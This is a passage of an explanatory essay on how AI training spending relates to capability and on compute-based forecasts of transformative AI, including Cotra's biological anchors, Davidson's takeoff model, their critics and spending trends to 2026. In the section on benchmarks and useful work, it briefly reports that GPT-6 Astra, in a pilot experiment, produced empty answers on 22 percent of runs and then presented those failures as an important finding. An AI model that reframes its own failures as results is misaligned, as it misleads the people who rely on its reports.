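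Competitors adopted the new method cheaply, and several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Epoch doubts, however, that efficiency alone can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, partly because the laboratory with more compute can copy ideas too.

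### When the money or labor did not deliver

All this evidence comes from methods that already worked. When nobody has a working method, even a careful cost estimate can mislead people, because the plan it covers may not produce the capability.

Alan Turing made one of the earliest such estimates in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He estimated the work needed to program a machine to play the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. The arithmetic is right, since 60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits is about 1.1 billion.

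The work Turing planned for sixty people adds up to 3,000 years. At the median pay of $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assume for AI staff, it would cost about $1 billion, the top of Infobae's range for training GPT-6 Astra. Companies now spend that much on a single model, so the budget was not absurd. But nobody knew what the sixty people should write. Turing saw this himself. He remarked that a faster method seemed desirable, and suggested building a simple machine that could learn and then teaching it. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play a persona, and reported in 2025 that people took it for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 had learned from text, much as Turing suggested. Turing's figure for storage was also far too low. The parameters of GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4.5, take up about 2.8 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each.

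In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering everyday facts and rules by hand, such as that people who die stay dead, in a logical language. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it held enough knowledge. According to a 2025 history of the project by Yuxi Liu, Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years, cost about $200 million, and accumulated 30 million rules and facts.

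Cyc got nearly six times the labor and 120 times the rules in Lenat's estimate, but it never began to learn by itself as he had hoped, though its company did sell systems for specialized uses. The project grew to many times the size at which Lenat had predicted a turning point. Its $200 million over forty years is very little by today's standards, so nobody has tried the method on the scale of a modern language model. Still, the main fault seems to have been in the method. People know far more than they can write down as rules, and Lenat's estimate could not include what nobody knew how to state.

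In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build parallel computers that would reason by logic and eventually understand speech, translate languages and answer questions like an expert. The program cost about $400 million, and its engineers built much of the planned hardware and software to run on it. But when the program ended in 1992, the machines still couldn't understand language or reason like an expert, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast enough that few customers needed special ones. More money might have produced faster machines, but the engineers lacked knowledge about how to represent language and the world, not speed in logical inference. The plan had assumed that this knowledge would come with the hardware.

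Driverless cars turned out differently because the capability did arrive, though later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. By 2022 companies had spent roughly $100 billion on the technology, according to a McKinsey figure reported by Bloomberg, but few people had ever ridden in a car without a driver. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that October. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

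Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, kept going. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that driverless cars were out of reach and the money had been wasted was mistaken. The forecasters of 2012 were also mistaken, because they underestimated how much work remained after a car could handle an ordinary drive. A commercial service also has to cope with rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and its operator has to show that it does so safely. Companies needed money to collect years of driving experience, but they also needed better machine learning, much of which came from outside the industry. A larger budget in 2012 would have bought more test cars, but not the learning methods available in 2022.

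### Results attract money

Spending and capability have risen together for more than a decade, partly because convincing results attract investors. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at $10 billion. Its first investment, in 2019, had been $1 billion. Other developers also found it much easier to raise money. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Publications*. The 2026 annual rate is about 90 times the 2023 total.

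Funders sometimes respond to a rival's plans before there are any results. American computer companies founded a research consortium, MCC, in 1982, largely in response to Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation project. MCC then hired Lenat to start Cyc. Like the Fifth Generation project, Cyc fell short of its goals.

A chart of spending against ability over the years exaggerates the effect of spending, because some of the spending is a response to ability. Comparisons within one family of models avoid this problem. A developer training several sizes of the same model chooses the sizes beforehand, so good results can't be the reason the larger ones received more compute. The Llama and Qwen results are therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the much longer historical trend, even though they come from only two families.

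The feedback can also cause spending to stop. An investor who funds the next run because the last one impressed people may quit after a disappointing one, as General Motors did with Cruise, even if more spending would eventually have worked.

### Benchmarks and useful work

Models have improved very quickly on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them. According to Epoch AI, for example, the leading models could barely beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later they won more than 90 percent of their games at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI has also been testing whether models can do its employees' jobs, with less impressive results.

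In Epoch AI's latest test, published on 17 November 2026, six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

An October round of tests with slightly older models shows more clearly how models fall short. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research project design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders checked the work against a list of the requirements they would apply to a person's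 work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. They still count this as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in the chart that it was unreadable.

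Models that score 65 percent may be less than 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since the requirements they miss may be the hard ones. The probabilities also multiply, as they do in multi-step tasks. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65 percent of the time, it meets all ten only about 1 percent of the time. To succeed in half its attempts, it would have to meet each one 93 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but other tests have found a similar gap between the share of requirements met and the share of tasks fully completed. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks in which models work through thousands of emails, messages and files from long projects. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of requirements of any model tested, but met all of them on just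 3 percent of the tasks.

Scores on work tests are rising too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as the professional who was paid for them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard when the index appeared, and Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from better software connecting the newer models to their tools. The projects also come with clear instructions, which most jobs lack, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could do those jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and two similar tests to accompany real usefulness, but they don't think high scores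 would show that AI can do digital jobs from start to finish.

Epoch AI's own test also has limits. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, and a model that failed on its only attempt might have succeeded on a second, or after a few comments from a colleague. The way tasks are selected lowers the scores too. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the average score may stay well below 100 percent even as models do more of the work.

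## How do forecasters turn spending into a date?

Forecasters can turn spending into a date by estimating how much compute a capability needs and then when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now named Coefficient Giving. Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* that the foundation, which funds work on AI safety, wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive.

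Cotra's milestone is a "transformative model", a single AI model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the year in which an AI project might be able to afford the compute to train one. This is narrower than estimating when the model will exist, because she mostly assumed that a project with a large enough budget could succeed.

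### How much compute is enough

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs. Cotra used the human brain as a guide, because it shows that general intelligence is possible. But training a model could resemble anything from one person growing up to the whole evolution of the brain, so she made six estimates, called the "biological anchors". She gave each a wide range and weighted it by how plausible she found it. The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and apply to a model trained with 2020 methods.

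| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network with a brain's processing power, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | (see above) |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | (see above) |
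| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to check. A common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain does about 10^24 operations while growing up. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She raised it because machines are usually much less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because the low figure would have made it quite likely that transformative AI already existed. By 2019, DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, but AlphaStar was not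 transformative.

Most of the weight is on the three neural-network anchors. For these, Cotra assumed a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, and that has as many parameters as such a network would normally have. She used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need, and then multiplied:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example

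The last quantity is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be a second for a model that predicts the next word, or years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. It describes the training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model.

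### What a developer could afford

Cotra then estimated how much effective compute the best-funded project could afford each year, given its budget, the price of computing and the progress of algorithms since 2020.

Forecasters set the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year equal to the share of the weighted compute estimates at or below the compute affordable that year.

Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasoning about later years. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value for a project this promising, raising another $100 billion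 to $500 billion. She expected the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, so she put the final run at about $100 billion in 2040. Spending would have to double roughly every two years from 2025 to reach that amount.

Spending on one training run cannot outgrow the economy forever, so Cotra limited it to 1 percent of the yearly GDP of the largest country. She based the limit on two American government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. A run at her limit would take a slightly larger share of GDP than Apollo did in an average peak year. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP was $233 billion in 2021. Epoch AI also used that figure as a threshold when it forecast training costs.

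| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Largest sum spent on one run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years |
| Limit on that sum | 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years up to a limit of 10^24 |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the milestone requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 75 million times the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that $1 billion buys in 2025. Each year the budget grows by a factor of 1.41 and the FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.32. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.5 years, they contribute another factor of 1.32 a year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so it would grow 75 million times in 20 years and reach the milestone in 2045. But the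 budget reaches the GDP limit in about 2042 and then grows only 3 percent a year, which delays the milestone until about 2047.

After doing this for every anchor, Cotra got a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overestimated the probability by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it by late dates, because researchers would by then have found other ways to build transformative AI. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

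### Small changes in growth, large changes in the date

Growth rates affect the date so much because the gap is enormous. Forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

years to close the gap = orders of magnitude in the gap ÷ log10(yearly growth of effective compute)

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and estimates near the middle of Cotra's range are around 10^35, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The gap would close in 21.6 years at the expected rate and in 11.7 years at the actual rate. At the factor of 2.5 a year that Cotra's long-run assumptions imply, it would take 30 years.

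If the true compute requirement is ten times higher than estimated, the forecast date is only 1.8 years later at the slower of Alexander's two growth rates, and less than a year later at the faster one. The choice among Cotra's anchors still matters a great deal, because they span thirteen orders of magnitude. An error in the growth rate is worse than a tenfold error in the requirement, because it compounds until available compute reaches the requirement.

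### AI that helps to build AI

In Cotra's model, nothing AI systems do before the milestone changes the date. Davidson (2023) dropped this assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, AI gradually takes over work throughout the economy, including research on chips and algorithms. Better AI attracts more investment and does more of the research that improves AI.

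To model this, Davidson defined the effective FLOP gap as the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. He weighted each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. In the abstract that Open Philanthropy published, his best guess for the ratio is 10,000, and his median estimate of the time developers would take to cross the gap is three years. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he puts the requirement for all tasks at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the 20 percent level would need about 10^32.

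Crossing four orders of magnitude in three years requires growth by a factor of about 21.5 each year. At a steady factor of 3.6 a year, it would take a little over seven years. The extra speed comes from the feedback. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research tasks at almost no cost, and all the tasks take equal effort. The researchers can then spend all their time on the other half and finish it twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent, they can work up to ten times as fast. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research earlier than the economy as a whole, so some of this speedup would come before the 20 percent level.

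The feedback is weaker if research also depends on experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. According to Alexander, adding the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's milestone also has a price condition. He counts a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that it would be profitable to reorganize the work for AI and that an organization could do so within a year. However, he mostly sets aside the cost of running the AI, because he expected AI to do a task more cheaply than a person soon after it could do the task at all. He based this on a calculation in his *Takeoff speeds report*. An A100 rents for about $1 an hour and does roughly 10^14 useful operations a second, so ten of them match the common estimate of a brain's computing power for $10 an hour. He added that the first systems able to do a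 job might be very expensive to run, and that strong demand could push up the price of chips. The $50,000 stock program would be an example of an expensive early system.

### How the inputs turned out

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements of recent trends into Davidson's model, and Alexander used the results to judge Cotra's forecast as well. Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing but ignored that developers were also training models for longer. In his view, their serious mistake was to put algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent.

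Cotra expected training budgets to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025 and then grow 1.4 times a year, which implies $1.4 billion in 2026. Infobae puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at $500 million to $1 billion, so her forecast was close for one made six years earlier. Her growth rate was less accurate. Cottier and colleagues found that spending grew 2.4 times a year through 2023, and if that growth continues, actual spending will soon exceed her forecast.

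The price of computing is harder to check because it depends on the method of calculation. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the final run of V3 did about 6 × 10^17 operations per dollar in 2024, close to the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra had assumed for 2025. In 2022 she raised her figure almost tenfold, partly because she had used an outdated chip and because large companies pay less than the public price. Hadshar reports that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate was higher than this revised figure. Calculating from a chip's purchase price and full speed gives several times more operations per dollar than calculating from rent and the useful work done. But even a tenfold disagreement moves the forecast date by only a year or two.

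The price of compute may also stop falling for a while. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that the short-term rent for Nvidia's newer chips had risen 40 percent since February. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of them, about twice the short-term rate. The essay argues that rents rise because a chip earns more as the models running on it improve. If one Nvidia H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, fifteen times its present rent. Competition among many such AIs would lower that figure. Cotra treated the price of compute as a matter of technology, but in a shortage it also depends on what other users will pay. A laboratory that uses its own chips avoids the higher rent but gives up the income it could earn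 by renting them out.

Cotra's error in estimating algorithmic progress came from the evidence she used, mainly Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She lengthened the study's halving time from 16 months to about two to three years, because researchers can optimize directly for a test like ImageNet but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecasting model. The table shows how correcting the halving time changes the time needed to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

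| Assumption | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, without her adjustment | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18.0 |
| Epoch AI's rate for language models | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| The same, with growth in physical compute also corrected | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

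Her adjustment accounts for less than half of the error from algorithmic progress, and most of that error came from relying on image recognition. Alexander explains that researchers have already found most of the savings on an easy task, so measured progress there is much slower than at the frontier. The better figure of 3 is also uncertain and depends on the scale of training.

Faster algorithmic progress also increases what a very large budget could achieve. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American government project spending a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan Project or Apollo could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, that run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP using 2020 methods. This is more than the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor but about a seventieth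 of the median of the medium-horizon anchor.

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and he concludes that correcting a single parameter would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. But Crox changed two inputs to a version of Davidson's model that had given 2040 for full automation of the economy. Faster growth of effective compute moved the date only to late 2034. He then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the work in AI research, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together the changes gave late 2028, and he settled on about 2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute.

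Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data and thought it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. So about half of the move toward 2030 came from measured trends, and the rest came from a judgment about how useful AI already was.

### What other forecasters expected developers to spend

Cotra's spending forecast looks better next to other people's. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts in related subjects. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024.

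| Forecast or estimate | Period | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | By the end of 2024 | $35 million |
| Experts' median, 2022 | By the end of 2024 | $60 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | By 2025 | $1 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 | Released February 2025 | About $400 million |

The superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about 11, and Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of 2.5. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 has the same error range as Cottier and colleagues' estimates, the true cost could be as high as $1 billion, but not nearly as low as $35 million. Cotra's slightly later deadline can't explain much of the difference. In 2022, after technology companies' share prices fell, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before.

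Someone had probably spent more than $35 million before the tournament ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an estimated cost of $40 million on its own chips and more at rental prices, but didn't announce the model until the following March. The forecasters were therefore extrapolating from an outdated public record. Some wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, and others pointed to cost cutting at Google and Meta. Hadshar explains that many started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked what companies could afford if they had a strong reason to spend.

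The assumed growth in spending has a large effect on the date. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years. Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050 when it uses their median answers for spending, hardware prices and algorithms. Spending growth is the largest single reason for the difference.

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain, is also sensitive to assumed spending growth. Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' inputs moved its median date from 2036 to 2065. Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow 34 to 91 percent a year, while the superforecasters assumed 6 to 11 percent. Cottier and colleagues measured a 2.4-fold annual increase, or 140 percent growth, which is faster than either range.

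The superforecasters didn't believe the dates these models gave, even with their own inputs. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75 percent for transformative AI by 2070, which the tournament defined as a year in which the world economy exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35 percent. Her definition is slightly different, but the size of the gap suggests that most of them doubted that affordable compute would lead to a transformed economy.

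### Does affordable compute lead to a method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected to that step in 2021, arguing that we can infer very little from the compute in a brain about when people will learn to build a mind. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computer programs use resources differently, so we can't work out what one needs from what the other uses. The compute required also depends on what researchers know, because better methods need less compute and no affordable amount is enough without a workable method.

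Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10^13 operations a second and expected computers to match it, and so to reach human-level intelligence, by about 2010. The fastest computers of 2010 were roughly a hundred times more powerful than that, but none had human-level intelligence. Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a brain but had said little about how anyone would find the right program. Cotra's anchors partly address this because they are estimates of the compute needed for training, which is the search for the right program and takes vastly more compute than running it.

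Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism did not apply because the model gives a bound, not a precise date. Training one gigantic model with 2020 methods is a crude way to build transformative AI. If researchers find a better way, transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the year in which the crude way becomes affordable is a rough latest date. Epoch AI similarly calls it a "soft upper bound". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called this forecast the most informative he knew of, but listed its many assumptions and uncertain estimates as weaknesses.

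The bound holds only if the anchors are high enough and compute is the main obstacle. A developer also has to give the AI an enormous number of tries during training at the work it is supposed to learn, which may be very hard for projects that take months. Defenders of the forecasting model answer that anyone with billions of dollars for chips can also pay for data and staff. That money helps if the missing data is merely expensive, but it wouldn't have helped Lenat, who lacked a method that worked.

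Karnofsky defends the model in a way that also makes it less useful. If 2050 is a rough latest date, the capability could arrive in 2028 or in 2048, and a foundation would spend its money very differently in those two cases. Cotra gave 2050 as her median, so readers had good reason to treat it as a best guess.

Yudkowsky expected transformative AI before 2050. He thought that if existing methods would take that long, the many people looking for new ones would probably find one sooner. Alexander thinks he was right about the date but wrong about the reason, because existing methods have improved quickly and no new paradigm has appeared.

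One reply to the retrospective disputes this, arguing that the reasoning training behind GPT-5 is the kind of new method Yudkowsky meant, since it let developers gain ability without the usual increase in training compute. A defender of Cotra answered that reasoning had added roughly two years of progress at almost no cost, but that as reasoning gets longer, it soon costs more than hiring people. If two years is about right, reasoning explains only a small part of the roughly twenty years by which Alexander thinks Cotra's date was off. Still, it shows that a gain can come from something the forecaster wasn't measuring.

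Nobody has yet built a transformative model, so both sides can only compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts. Forecasters can already check her figures for spending and algorithms against actual data, but not her anchors.

### Dependence on a few numbers

A forecast with many parts can depend almost entirely on one or two of them. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mainly an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any requirement becomes affordable, even one as large as the evolution anchor. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful for calculating a date from this one.

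Nostalgebraist also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on little research and essentially one study of image recognition. He mentioned this almost in passing, but the forecast turned out to be the input with the largest error. Cotra had openly said how little time she spent on it, and he complained that she had spent her time on less important things.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, explained why the model's forecast didn't better reflect the possibility of such an error. Cotra treated the compute requirement as uncertain but used single values for the rates at which algorithms and chip prices improve. If the gap is known to be twelve orders of magnitude and growth is fixed at 3.6 times a year, the model gives a single date, 21.6 years away. If growth could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times a year,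 the date could be 12 to 30 years away. By leaving out this uncertainty, Cotra underestimated the chance of early dates. Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

In the reply to Alexander, the critic also questions whether averaging helps here. Rough estimates often work well because independent errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7 rather than 32. But this works only when each guess has some connection to the quantity being estimated. Most of the evolution anchor is computation done by worms over hundreds of millions of years. The critic doubts that this has any connection to training an AI system, and distrusts the other anchors for the same reason.

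Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The worms therefore had little effect on the median, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong. Replacing it with one a thousand times lower would make the date about five years earlier at Cotra and Davidson's expected growth rate.

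### Starting from time horizons and revenue

Newer forecasters have less need of the brain, because they can start from what AI systems already do. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses trends in time horizons and revenue in its 2026 forecasts. The calculation for time horizons resembles Cotra's, but with task length in place of compute:

years until due = doubling time in years × log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

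According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. It would reach three working weeks, or 120 hours, in about a year, and three working months, or about 500 hours, in 20 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, it would take 20 months to reach three working weeks and almost three years to reach three working months.

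This method uses measured ability, so nobody has to guess how many operations a mind requires. It includes progress from any source, such as the reasoning methods missing from Cotra's model. But the trend leaves out cost, and the required horizon is still a guess. Alexander also warns that a horizon on METR's chart may not mean the same thing in real work.

Revenue reflects some of what time horizons leave out, since customers pay only for work they consider worth the price. If AI did most of the world's office work, the companies selling it would presumably earn trillions of dollars a year, so a forecaster can estimate when their revenue would reach that level at its current growth rate. Revenue of $100 billion a year that tripled annually would pass $10 trillion in a little over four years. Revenue also helps forecasters predict budgets. Cotra had to guess how much a technology company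 might borrow for a project that had earned nothing, whereas a forecaster today can look at what AI companies earn and how much of it they spend on training.

The drawback is that revenue depends on price and how quickly customers adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. Revenue can triple because more companies buy a system that has hardly improved. It can also lag behind ability, as Davidson points out about economic measures generally in the *Takeoff speeds report*. A laboratory may use its best model for its own research long before selling it.

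Both trends come from years when developers more than doubled their training spending annually. Whitfill and colleagues' results suggest that if spending growth slowed, time horizons would grow more slowly too, and a forecast that simply extended the old trend would put the milestone too early.

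## How long can spending keep growing?

Spending on AI has been growing several times faster than the economy, so its growth must eventually slow. People have been predicting when that will happen since at least 2018, and their first predictions were only partly right.

### Early predictions

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every three and a half months. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but thought it could continue for several more years.

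Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how many:

years left = log10(largest affordable run ÷ present run) × years per tenfold rise in cost

The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had cost about $10 million. If the American government would spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one run, the trend could last another five to six years. If a large technology company would spend at most $20 billion, it could last about four. Chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

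Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute* (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At the cloud prices of the time, a training run that kept to the trend would cost more than the Apollo program did in a year by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027.

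Dates like these change little even when the estimates behind them differ widely, because the trend is so steep. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, while Carey put it at about 0.5 percent. That roughly fourfold difference moves the date by only about seven months, the time the trend takes to double twice.

All three were right that the trend could not last, and it had already broken. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reports that the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the three years before. When GPT-4 came out, a run on the old trend line would have been about 80 times as large as GPT-4's.

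But developers slowed down long before they reached any limit on what they could afford. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train, while Carey's limit for a private company was $20 billion. Costs kept growing after the trend broke, by a factor of 2.4 a year through 2023 according to Cottier and colleagues. The reported range for GPT-6 Astra tops out at $1 billion, a twentieth of Carey's private limit.

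The arithmetic gives the latest date by which a particular growth rate must end, but it doesn't show what growth will follow. Lohn and Musser went further in expecting progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on large increases in compute. They advised governments to concentrate on training and attracting researchers rather than outspending rivals on computing. Developers have since improved their algorithms a great deal, but they have also kept buying far more compute.

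### Spending in 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they can grow faster than the cost of a single training run. Customers also help pay for this spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

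OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, mainly from the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. How fast the laboratories can grow therefore depends on how much the hyperscalers can build.

Capital spending on AI (money for things that last for years, such as chips and buildings) will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1 percent of world output, or 3 percent of American GDP. Financial analysts raised their forecasts for the year by half between January and July, according to figures from The Next Web (2026).

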